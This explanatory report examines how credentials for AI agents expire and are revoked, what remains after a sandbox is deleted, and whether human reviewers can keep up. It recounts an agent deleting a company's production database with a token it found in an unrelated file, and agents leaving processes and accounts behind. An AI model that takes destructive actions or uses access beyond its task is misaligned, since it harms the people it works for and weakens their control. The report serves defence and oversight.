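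GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers. It also acknowledges that many valid secrets give access to little of importance, and that no automatic test exists for the kinds that make up 46% of critical secrets. Still, a static key stays valid if its owner does nothing, and these keys have been public for up to four years.

AI agents are adding to the number of long-lived credentials. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Such a file may contain a database password that works long after the agent has finished its task.

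### A theft that took three minutes

Expiry does not stop a thief who finishes before the credential expires. Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Hundreds of companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens that gave access to those records.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and then took tokens from Drift's cloud environment. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The stolen tokens included refresh tokens, and Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

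Cloudflare was again one of the victims. According to its timeline (Cloudflare, 2025), the intruder first logged in on 12 August, explored during parts of the next two days, and returned on 16 August to count the support cases. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of those cases in just over three minutes.

The five days of preparation required access that kept working. A thief who had only a one-hour token and no means of renewing it would have lost access long before 17 August. But someone who already knew what to copy could have copied it in four minutes with the same token. Tokens that expired soon enough to prevent that would have to be renewed every minute or two.

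A better defence against this kind of theft is to make the stolen copy useless. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A bound token works only for a particular request or connection, or only together with a secret key that the rightful holder keeps. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends bound tokens, and describes how AWS has customers sign each request so that the signature authorises only that action. Binding helps less if the thief controls the holder's computer. If Drift had stored such keys next to its tokens, the intruders could have taken both.

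Stolen data can also contain further credentials. Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves searched the copied records for AWS keys, passwords and other access tokens. Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its services in its stolen support cases and rotated them all. Other companies' keys may have been in the same records, and cancelling the Drift tokens would not have revoked them.

### How long revocation takes

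A company that discovers a theft can revoke the credential before it expires, but some systems may go on accepting it. Many tokens are self-contained, so the receiving system checks the signature and end date without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but a revoked token can still pass the check. If a company revokes a one-hour token after five minutes, the token may work for another 55, and an AI agent can do a lot in that time. Systems also store the results of recent checks for reuse, which can let a revoked credential through. Microsoft had to clear such stored data from several systems to invalidate everything that came from the stolen key.

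The alternative is to record every token in a database and look it up each time someone uses it. Revocation can then take effect at the next request. The lookup also exposes forged tokens, since the issuer has no record of them. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google has moved to this method as far as possible and shortened the lives of its self-contained tokens. The board notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

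In all three break-ins, however, days or weeks passed before access ended:

| Break-in | First known use | End of access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key | 15 May 2023 | 24 June 2023 | 40 |
| Credentials Cloudflare missed | 14 November 2023 | 24 November 2023 | 10 |
| Drift tokens | 8 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 12 |

Standard logs went back only 30 days, so the hackers may have started using the Microsoft key even earlier. Speeding up revocation by an hour would have made little difference in any of these cases, because most of the time went on noticing the intruders and working out how they got in.

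Customers may also learn of a theft late. On 20 August, Salesloft asked Drift users to reconnect the application to Salesforce, which would cancel their existing tokens. The notice didn't mention that anyone had stolen those tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned three days later that it was affected. Expiry works even if nobody has discovered the theft. Access would have ended sooner in all three cases if the credentials had lasted a week and the thief could neither renew them nor steal new ones.

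### Why forced password changes failed

Organisations applied the same reasoning to passwords for decades. If employees have to choose a new password every few months, a thief with the old one should lose access. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, using the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university, where users had to change their passwords and couldn't reuse one for a year.

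In one study, a program took a user's old password and tried small changes to it, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". When the program could make many guesses, as a thief can with a stolen password file, it found the next password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. It broke 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a login page.

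If passwords expire every 90 days, a thief who steals one at a random time should have access for 45 days on average. If the thief has a 41% chance of guessing each new password, the renewal formula gives about 108 days. The true average is probably higher, because people repeat their habits. Among users who had made this kind of small change before, the program found the next password for 63%. But Zhang and colleagues could study only the passwords they had cracked, so people with very strong passwords may be underrepresented.

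The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a US government standard, forbids organisations from requiring periodic password changes. The previous edition only advised against them. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

Forced password changes failed mainly because people had to invent and remember each new password, so they chose one similar to the old one. Software can generate a random key that doesn't depend on the previous key, so the evidence on passwords is not a reason to avoid rotating the keys of programs and AI agents.

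### Why shorter lives work for web certificates

Websites use certificates to prove to browsers that they are genuine. Browser makers and certificate issuers agree on a maximum lifetime, which they have cut repeatedly, partly because browsers don't reliably find out when an issuer revokes a certificate. The limit was 39 months in 2015 and fell to 200 days in March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

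A company with 1,000 certificates once needed less than one renewal a day. Under the 47-day limit it will need at least 21 a day, which is impractical by hand but easy for software. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, has offered free 90-day certificates since 2015. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and the issuer replies with a random value. The program publishes that value at an agreed place on the site. The issuer checks that the value is there, which confirms that the applicant controls the web address, and then issues the certificate. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires.

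Automatic renewal of a website's certificate includes a new check that the applicant controls the web address. Someone who has sold the address will fail this check and can no longer get new certificates for that address. But nobody checks whether the website still serves a purpose, so a forgotten site will renew its certificate for as long as its server runs.

Companies could use the same idea for employees and agents by having software check a relevant fact at each renewal, such as whether a clerk still works in accounts or an agent's project is still open. This wouldn't catch every unneeded permission, but if personnel records are up to date, it could cut off many of the departed and transferred employees whose access auditors keep finding.

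### Outages and the pressure for longer lives

When a credential expires before its replacement is in place, legitimate users lose access. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software left millions of O2 customers in Britain without mobile data for most of a day.

A mistake in rotating credentials can also disrupt services. Cloudflare reports that mistaken changes to its service tokens disrupted several of its products in January 2023. Engineers fixed the problem by restoring the original values, but one update during the repair overwrote a token again, and four products failed for another seven minutes.

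Such failures give staff a reason to prefer long-lived credentials. Suppose a company rotates 1,000 credentials by hand, and one rotation in 1,000 causes an outage. Yearly rotation causes one outage a year, and monthly rotation causes 12. Staff notice these outages but don't see the break-ins that shorter credential lifetimes prevented. Microsoft's decision to stop rotating its consumer keys after an outage fits this pattern. GitGuardian says that teams leave leaked secrets in place because rotating them could bring down working systems.

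Companies can make rotation safer by letting the old and new credentials both work for a while. Staff or software install the new credential and confirm that every program has switched to it before cancelling the old one. A stolen copy of the old credential keeps working during the overlap, so the overlap should be short. Someone also has to make sure the old credential is cancelled, or the company will have two valid credentials instead of one.

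## What does deleting a sandbox remove, and what remains?

Deleting a disposable sandbox removes what is inside it. It doesn't remove anything the agent created on other systems or withdraw the grants that let the agent reach those systems. Many platforms also save the agent's conversation or notes, so the agent may start in the next sandbox with much of what it learned in the last one.

### From clean image to deletion

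A sandbox starts from an image, which is a saved copy of an operating system and common tools. The platform usually runs the sandbox as a container, which shares the core of the host computer's operating system, or as a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Virtual machines offer strong isolation, but they often take tens of seconds to start, according to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025).

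*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the life cycle of a sandbox on a platform for training agents. Whoever creates the sandbox chooses its image, maximum lifetime, and limits on computing power and network access. While the agent works in it, files, installed software and running services persist from one command to the next. The sandbox ends when somebody stops it or its lifetime runs out.

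Software companies used single-use environments before they had coding agents. GitHub provides a new virtual machine for most of the build runners it hosts, which are machines that build and test code. Its smallest runners instead use a new container for each job, which shuts down automatically afterwards, according to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*. For companies that use their own machines, GitHub (2021) introduced an option that unregisters a machine after one job, but the company still has to wipe it.

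Platforms for coding agents differ in when they delete a sandbox. Mistral, a French AI company, deletes it when a session finishes, fails or times out, according to its *Limits and lifecycle*. A session can last up to 24 hours and can wait three hours for a user's reply. OpenAI may delete a sandbox an hour after all activity and keep-alive signals stop. Keep-alive signals continue between the agent's turns, so a connected sandbox can last much longer than an hour. Developers can request earlier deletion, but the request may fail while the agent is still running, and they then have to repeat it.

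### One task and its leftovers

Suppose the company asks a coding agent to produce a weekly report on customer complaints. The agent copies the company's code into its sandbox, installs a charting program, downloads 500 complaints and starts a test database. It then writes the report program, which a programmer merges into the company's main code.

To run the report every Monday, the agent rents a cloud server, schedules a job there and creates an account with a key to the complaints database. It emails a sample report to the support team and uploads the 500 complaints to a file-sharing service for a colleague to check. Finally, it saves a note about how the database works.

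Deleting the sandbox erases the local copy of the code, the charting program, the downloaded complaints, the test database and any credentials stored there. It also stops every process running inside. The rest survives:

| What survives | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Merged code | Reverting the change, although the project's history keeps the old version |
| Cloud server | An end date, or a clean-up program that deletes servers labelled with finished tasks |
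| Scheduled job | An end date that somebody has to extend if the report is still needed |
| New account | Closing it when the project ends |
| Access key | Revocation, or expiry without automatic renewal |
| Email | Deletion from every mailbox, which doesn't undo its influence on people who have read it |
| Uploaded complaints | Deletion by the file-sharing service and by everyone who made a copy |
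| Saved note | Deletion from the agent's memory store |

The company wants to keep some of these, since the report can't run on Monday without the server, the job and the key. So somebody has to decide which to remove, as in an access review. But nobody needs the uploaded complaints once the colleague has finished checking.

Some leftovers can't be fully removed, so controls are also needed before the agent acts. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of coding agents, recommends human approval for deploying software, publishing packages and other actions that can have effects outside the sandbox. Approval helps only if the approver looks more closely than most of Anthropic's testers did.

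A schedule stored outside the sandbox can also start the agent again. In Anthropic's cloud service, tasks scheduled within a session are lost when the platform reclaims the machine. But GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes automations that run GitHub's coding agent on a schedule or when a certain event occurs, and deleting one sandbox doesn't cancel these automations.

The platform may keep copies too. OpenAI saves files from a designated output folder, and developers can still download them after the sandbox expires. Mistral keeps the session history for a period that depends on the customer's plan. Anthropic lets users delete a session and its data permanently, but archiving a session only takes it off the main list.

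### Credentials and connections

Deleting a sandbox deletes its copy of a credential, but the credential still works for anyone who has another copy. Keeping the credential out of the sandbox altogether is safer. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* says that its sandbox can use the user's GitHub access token, and advises users to supply only test credentials or ones with minimal privileges. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes a stricter arrangement for its coding agent, Codex, in which setup scripts can use secrets but the platform removes those secrets before the agent starts.

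Anthropic normally keeps the user's real GitHub credentials on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the sandbox has only a limited credential, which an intermediary program checks and exchanges for the real one. The agent therefore can't leak the real credential. It can push code only to the branch, or separate line of work, assigned to its session.

The connection to GitHub remains on the user's account after the sandbox is deleted, so the next session can use it. Plugins, which add tools or instructions to the agent, also remain, including any that Claude suggests and the user accepts during a task. A company can therefore accumulate standing access even if it deletes every sandbox on time.

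What an agent leaves on outside services can also help later agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test in which agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. The institute needed GitHub's help to remove what remained.

### Work that finishes after the clean-up

A clean-up can fail because it comes too early. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) demonstrated this by replaying fixed agent actions in pairs of runs. The first run asked a shared service to change a value and ended when the service acknowledged the request. In 150 of the 200 pairs, the service made the change after a delay of 25 to 250 milliseconds. By then the second run had set its own starting value, and the late change overwrote that value in all 150.

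When the researchers waited for the change to finish, then restored the value and checked it, the problem disappeared in all 200 pairs. They built the delays into the test, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. But a company can still apply the lesson by stopping the scheduled job before deleting its output.

Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten tests for AI agents. For eight tests, the documentation clearly explained what was reset or deliberately kept. Work could continue in the background in eight of the ten, but the documentation for those tests never fully explained what happened to that work when the agent stopped. Only one person coded the documentation, and the developers may have safeguards they haven't published.

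The researchers propose an "open-effects record", which lists every unfinished operation and every resource that may outlast a run. Each entry includes an identifier, the system responsible and the current status. They designed it to make test scores more reliable, but a company could use it as a clean-up list. For the complaints report, the list would include the server, the job, the account, the key and the uploaded file.

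Software that carries out the agent's tool calls could fill in most of this record automatically. The company would have to store the record outside the sandbox, or it would be deleted along with the sandbox. An empty record wouldn't prove that nothing was left, because the agent might have created something through a command the software didn't recognise.

### How much do agents leave behind?

A search found no published count of the accounts, keys or cloud servers that agents leave behind per task. The closest measurement is of disk space. *ThunderAgent* (2026) found that, in a system that didn't delete the images of finished tasks, disk use rose in proportion to the number of tasks agents had processed until it exceeded the system's capacity. The earlier model predicts this steady growth when nothing is removed, although an old image usually wastes space without giving anyone access.

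*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that responded to routine requests by starting background processes and scheduled jobs with no end condition, but it doesn't report how often this happened. One agent, Ash, warned a user that doing this for ten files would make the processes hard to stop later, but left the existing ones running. Deleting the machine would have stopped any that were running on it.

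A company could measure what its agents leave behind by listing its accounts, keys and cloud resources before and after a sample of tasks. Even a low rate of leftovers could matter. If agents completed 1,000 tasks a day and one in 100 left an unneeded account with access to a database, the company would gain ten excess grants a day. This is the same rate as in the earlier example, where quarterly reviews with a catch rate of 0.5 left 1,350 in place.

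### Why access leaves a trace in the session

Withdrawing an agent's access doesn't remove what it has already read. A language model works from its context, which includes the conversation so far and the contents of files it has opened. Pirch and colleagues compare context to a computer's working memory and saved files to its disk. If the agent reads the complaints at 10:00 and loses permission at 10:20, they can still be in its context at 10:40.

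For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues attach security properties to the whole session. Each permission the agent receives adds its properties to a list, and withdrawing the permission doesn't take them off. Let Π be the properties already on the list, Q the properties of a new request and P a forbidden combination. The system refuses the request if

P ⊆ Π ∪ Q,

which means that the list and the request together contain every part of the forbidden combination.

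Customer complaints are sensitive and written by strangers, so from 10:00 the list has two of the three parts of the main forbidden combination. The third is a way to send information out. At 10:40, the agent asks for permission to post on a public website. The session rule blocks the request because it would complete the combination. A check of only the agent's current permissions might approve it, since the agent no longer has access to sensitive data.

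The rule is deliberately cautious. It counts every permission the agent has held, so an agent that received access to the complaints but never opened one would get the same refusal. The list also never gets shorter during a session, so an agent in a long session may end up unable to do harmless work.

The list can safely be cleared only when the system discards the agent's context, so a new sandbox isn't enough. When Anthropic reclaims an idle machine and the user reopens the session, the agent gets a new machine but its conversation history returns. The downloaded complaints are gone from the disk, but any that the agent read may be back in its context. This still counts as the same session under Parkinson and colleagues' rule.

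The agent can't clear the list by requesting a new session, because the system creates one only when the owner starts a task. Any sub-agents it starts inherit its list. But the rule can't track information that passes to an unrelated person or agent. If the complaints agent emails a customer's details to a colleague, the colleague's agent may read them in a session with an empty list. The rule also assumes that the platform discards the agent's memory and caches when the session ends, but many products are designed to keep them.

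### Saved memory undoes part of the reset

The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied add relevant long-term memories to the prompt for each new task. If the complaints agent saved a customer's details in its notes, a later session could load them without any record that they were sensitive. Storing the security properties with each note would prevent this, but one sensitive note could then restrict every session that loaded it.

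Companies have a strong reason to keep their agents' memory anyway. GitHub (2026) compared versions of its Copilot coding agent with and without memory. Developers merged 90% of the agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. GitHub sells Copilot, and a merged change isn't necessarily a good one, but a company that saw such a gain would be reluctant to erase its agents' memory after every task.

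When a Copilot agent saves a fact about a code project during one session, other agents and users with access to that project's memory can also use it in other sessions. GitHub deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, but that period may restart whenever an agent checks and uses a memory, so one that an agent uses every few weeks may never expire.

Renewal does involve a check, in which the agent looks at the code that supports a fact about a project before relying on that fact. In GitHub's tests, agents consistently detected planted memories that contradicted the code. But this check establishes only whether a fact is still true, not whether the agent should keep it. For example, a note about where the company stores its passwords would pass the check for as long as the passwords stayed there.

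GitHub (2026) lets administrators turn memory off for a project, which stops agents from reading or adding facts about it but leaves existing facts in storage. Asking the agent to forget something only lowers that memory's rating, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. To delete a memory permanently, someone has to use the GitHub settings.

A company can test what its agents carry over by clearing their context and keeping only the saved files. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses this design to study whether agents' tendency to agree with users persists. An agent has a five-turn conversation, during which it may save files. The researchers then clear its context and ask three more questions, so the first conversation can affect its answers only through the files it saved.

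### Warm environments and saved sandboxes

Starting from a clean image takes time, so platforms prepare environments in advance. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent starts 20% faster with Actions custom images* (2026) reports the gain for its coding agent. The reset still works if the platform prepares the environment before any agent starts work. Anthropic, for instance, saves a copy of the files after the user's setup script runs and reuses it for about seven days. Software the agent installs later doesn't carry over to other sessions.

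Mistakes in the setup carry over to new sessions. If the setup script installed a malicious package and the company started 20 sessions a day, about 140 sessions could begin with that package in the week before the prepared copy expired. OpenAI keeps Codex's prepared copies for up to 12 hours, but on business plans everyone who uses the environment shares them.

The reset fails more completely when a platform saves the agent's own work before deleting the sandbox. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that removes sandboxes temporarily. The system saves the files in certain folders and a record of how to rebuild the environment, and deletes the sandbox only after both are safely stored. When the agent has more to do, the system builds a new sandbox and puts the files back. Any password the agent had saved in those folders would be restored too.

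## Can human reviewers keep up with AI agents?

People can't check every grant of access that AI agents receive, because companies expect the number of agents to grow much faster than any team of reviewers could. Agents also act so quickly that a review may come weeks too late. Companies can solve much of this problem by making most access expire automatically and delaying irreversible actions long enough for someone to step in.

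### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations and payments. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

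To do this, the agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the account. The deletion took nine seconds and also wiped the backups in the same volume. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, though a model's explanation of its own past actions may not be accurate.

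Railway confirms the main facts. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent used a long-lived token with the widest scope Railway offers. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be narrowed, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including a token for a single project or environment. He admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. As he describes them, these tokens mainly limit where a holder can act. A token for the test environment would have saved the database, but PocketOS may have needed one for the live environment for its web addresses, and that token might still have allowed the deletion.

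Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but revoking the token then would not have saved anything. Thirty hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Railway has since made deletions by programs reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were.

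An access review probably wouldn't have prevented this. PocketOS still needed the token for its web addresses, and Crane says nobody there knew it could do more. Written rules against destructive commands didn't stop the agent either. A token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it.

### Days and months to remove access

The PocketOS deletion is a single case, but it shows how fast an agent can use excess access. People may take months to remove such access, judging by the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from Verizon, an American telecoms company. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives the median time to deal with a secret leaked on GitHub as 94 days. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers the latest edition, which found that fixing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in outside suppliers'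 cloud accounts took almost eight months.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Agent deletes PocketOS's database | 9 seconds |
| Intruder copies Cloudflare's support cases | about 3 minutes |
| Excess grant waits for its first quarterly review | 45 days on average |
| Owner deals with a secret leaked on GitHub | 94 days (median) |
| Suppliers fix half of their weak passwords and badly set permissions | almost 8 months |

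Verizon's median of 94 days for dealing with leaked secrets may be too optimistic, because GitGuardian found that most secrets leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026. Verizon's figure may leave out secrets that nobody ever dealt with. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the 2026 DBIR uses data from 2025, before the latest AI models.

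Verizon's figures on software flaws, reported in the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, suggest what happens when the workload rises. The typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38%. *Security Stagflation* adds that some programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws have closed because of their backlogs. Fixing software is different work from reviewing access, but in both cases people must work through a list that grows faster than they can clear it.

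### How many agents are there?

Most counts of non-human identities come from companies that sell tools for managing them. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 security leaders, found 109 for every human identity and classed 79 of them as AI agents. Entro Security's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (2025) puts the overall ratio at 144 to 1, while SecureW2 mentions estimates as low as 17 to 1.

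The estimates differ so much partly because the industry hasn't agreed on what to count, as *Machine identities outnumber humans* points out. A program with an account, two keys and a certificate could count as one identity or four. Security Point Break's *The identity industry found a better customer* (2026) also calls the numbers "fuzzy".

The growth forecasts also deserve caution. Companies in the Palo Alto Networks survey expected 85% more AI agents within a year, according to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*. But they expected 56% more human identities too, and few companies hire that fast, so they either counted several accounts per person or tended to guess high. If all their forecasts came true, the ratio of machine to human identities would rise only from 109 to about 124.

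Companies' ability to remove these identities matters more. Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure* cites a survey by the software company ManageEngine in which only 12% of respondents said they had automated the management of non-human identities from creation to removal. Many of the others rely on periodic reviews or track the identities case by case. The Palo Alto Networks survey found that most companies could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could say when the agents' permissions ended.

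### How much work agents would make for reviewers

The capacity formula gives a rough estimate from these figures. In the European campaign, reviewers made about 68,000 decisions in a quarter and revoked 887 grants, or 9.9 a day. The estimate assumes that new excess grants appeared at the same rate, keeping the stock stable, and that 22.8% of all grants were excess, as the experts guessed. If every grant the reviewers looked at had been excess, they would have removed about 43 a day (9.9/0.228). At that pace and catch rate, the stock of excess grants would grow without limit if about 43 or more new ones appeared each day.

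Now suppose the company has 15,000 employees, each with one AI agent, and the number of agents grows by 85% a year, or about 35 new agents a day. If each new agent leaves behind one excess grant, the daily total rises to 45, which is already too many.

The company could ask its 855 reviewers to make more decisions. The next table shows how many each would have to make to keep the excess share of the list at 22.8%. It assumes that each decision takes eight seconds, as it did for the students.

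| AI agents per employee | New excess grants per day | Decisions per reviewer per quarter | Time per reviewer per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 11 minutes |
| 1 | 45 | 360 | 48 minutes |
| 10 | 360 | 2,900 | 6 hours |
| 79 | 2,770 | 22,300 | 50 hours |

Reviewers could keep up with one agent per employee, but with 79 per employee they would spend more than a week per quarter on reviews. If each decision took a minute, which is more realistic when someone has to look up what a permission does, they would need about 47 of the roughly 60 working days in a quarter. All these figures depend on the assumption that each new agent leaves one excess grant, which nobody seems to have measured.

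Hiring more reviewers would help only for a while, because at 85% annual growth the number of agents doubles in less than 14 months and the reviewers' work grows almost as fast. Raising the catch rate to the students' 76% would help more. Reviewers would need to make about a thirteenth as many decisions, although they would also revoke a lot of needed access. But the number of agents can keep growing even after the catch rate reaches its limit of 100%.

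The most effective step for the company is to reduce the number of excess grants each agent leaves. If automatic expiry cut that number from one per agent to one per 100 agents, the company with 79 agents per employee would gain about 38 excess grants a day, fewer than it would with one agent per employee and no expiry.

### Personal agents without a reviewer

In a company, somebody could at least review an agent's access. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse work through accounts that their users connect, such as email. The user grants the access and benefits from it. She is also the only person likely to review it, and no auditor will ask her for evidence that she did.

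How the access ends depends on how she connected the account. If she used OAuth, the email service issues the tokens and sets how long they last. She can usually revoke them in that service's settings, but deleting the agent's app from her phone may leave them valid. If she gave the agent her password, she has to change it and may also have to end any open sessions.

NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. A service may then be unable to tell the agent from its user, so it can't cut off one without the other. FIDO, an industry group that sets login standards, is looking at separate credentials for agents, tied to the user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. *Back to the Future* also reports wide agreement that the secure option has to be the easy one for consumers.

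The email service could easily ask every few months whether the user still wants the connection, and end it if she doesn't answer. This would remove connections she has forgotten. It would do less about connections she remembers but no longer needs, because clicking "yes" takes less thought than figuring out what would stop working without them.

### Deleting permissions that nobody uses

Since people remove access so slowly, software could do it for them. Netflix's Repokid, a free program for Amazon's cloud, removes permissions that a role hasn't used for a set time. Cloud providers also offer recommenders, which suggest removing unused permissions but typically leave the decision to an administrator, who may have thousands of suggestions to check and so face much the same problem as a reviewer.

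Full automation would avoid that problem but could remove a lot of needed access. Deleting every permission unused for 90 days would remove 96 out of every 100, including at least 73 that people need, according to the earlier rough comparison of Oso's usage figures with the experts' estimate. The method should work better for an ordinary program that does the same job every night, because 90 days without use is then better evidence that a permission isn't needed. An AI agent's tasks vary more, so its usage record may be nearly as hard to interpret as a person's.

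The harm from wrongly removing a permission depends mainly on how quickly the holder can get it back. Suppose a company automatically deletes 750 permissions, each of which someone needs once a year. It will get about two requests a day to restore one. If restoring a permission takes a minute, hardly anyone will mind. If it takes a day, employees will wait a total of 750 days a year, and one of them may be an engineer trying to repair a crashed database.

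Automatic deletion works best together with just-in-time access, because the holder can then request a deleted permission again. As with other just-in-time access, somebody has to check these requests, or a thief using the holder's account could restore every deleted permission.

### Revoking access when something happens

Ninety days is a long time for an agent to keep access it doesn't need. Event-driven revocation ends access as soon as a specified event occurs, such as an employee's departure or the end of a project. FEMA's automatic controls worked this way and eventually closed most of the accounts its staff had missed.

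For agents, the event can be suspicious behaviour. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. At PocketOS, the agent searched an unrelated file for a token before it deleted the database. A system that cut off its access at that moment could have saved the database, whereas an alarm about the deletion would have come too late.

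False alarms limit how sensitive such a system can be. Suppose, for illustration, that agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and one task in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong. A detector that catches every dangerous task but also stops 1% of harmless ones will interrupt about ten harmless tasks a day and one dangerous task every ten days. Staff who restore access after 100 false alarms may restore it after the real one too. The same problem arises with any detector for rare events. A company can reduce the disruption from false alarms if the system revokes only the dangerous permissions, so the agent can continue harmless work.

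### AI systems as access reviewers

AI systems could also review access. The closest measurements are of Anthropic's automatic checker for single commands, which did far better than human testers but still missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. It may be harder to judge whether someone still needs an access grant, because the reviewer has no specific request to compare the grant with.

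Suppose an AI reviewer nevertheless checked the European company's whole list every day and caught 83% of the excess grants each time. The average excess grant would then last about 17 hours by the formula for fixed intervals, compared with the earlier estimate of 4.6 years.

But frequent reviews also create more opportunities for wrongful removal. By the experts' estimate, the company had about 55,000 needed grants. If the AI reviewer wrongly removed one in 1,000 of them each day, people would lose 55 needed grants a day, and each grant would have a 31% chance of being wrongly removed at least once in a year. The students revoked more than 11% of needed access in one review. At that rate, four reviews a year would give each needed grant about a 39% chance of being wrongly removed at least once. To do no more harm than a quarterly reviewer, a daily reviewer has to make about 90 times fewer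 mistakes per decision. It could avoid many mistakes by reconsidering a grant only when something relevant has changed.

A second AI reviewer may add less protection than it seems to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by several agents for actions of moderate risk. If two independent checkers each missed 17% of dangerous actions, about 3% would get past both. But two copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so nearly 17% might get past both. Malicious text that fools one copy could also fool the other.

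### What governments advise

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on 1 May that advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Under the guidance, credentials should expire when the job is complete, and powerful actions should require just-in-time credentials. Systems should check an agent's authority at every request, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Organisations should also keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any unlisted agent.

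The guidance warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. It still says that a person should approve actions that have a large effect or are hard to reverse, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice that mentions live monitoring and ways to halt an agent.

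NIST is more worried about asking people for approval too often. *Back to the Future* compares permission prompts to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "approve". Users who see too many prompts from an agent may likewise approve them without thinking. The two positions are compatible if high-impact actions are rare, but an agent that manages servers may take them throughout the day.

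NIST has not yet published a finished guide. In February 2026 it released a draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to ask what such a guide should contain. The questions include whether an agent should have a lasting identity or a new one for each task, and how to issue and revoke its credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, as Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, notes. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, says that NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more. (The page now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI".)

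The joint guidance recommends controls for companies to build but contains no error rates for them. It has no estimates of how many dangerous actions a second agent will miss or how many prompts a person can handle before approving them blindly.

### Should people write only the rules?

One response is for people to write the policy and let software make the individual decisions. A manager might decide once that complaints agents may read the complaints database during a task but never export it, and software would apply that rule to every request. People tend to be poor at reviewing individual requests, since Claude Code's users approved at least 93% of permission prompts. A company may have millions of requests but only a few hundred rules, so people have time to think about each rule. They can also test a new rule on last month's requests to see what it would have allowed.

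People may approve rules as carelessly as they approve requests, and the broad rules that many Claude Code users have created suggest that some do. A careless rule also does more damage, because one wrong rule for 10,000 agents can create 10,000 excess grants, while wrongly approving one request creates only one. Those grants may go unnoticed because they all comply with the policy.

This objection is strongest where the person who writes the rules is also the one annoyed by the prompts, as with Claude Code. A company can have someone else write the rules, set an end date for each one and require a second person to approve any rule that widens access. It can also plant faulty rules among the proposals and count how many its reviewers catch. Until companies have such figures, the idea that people judge rules better than requests is a guess, though a reasonable one because there are fewer rules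 to review.

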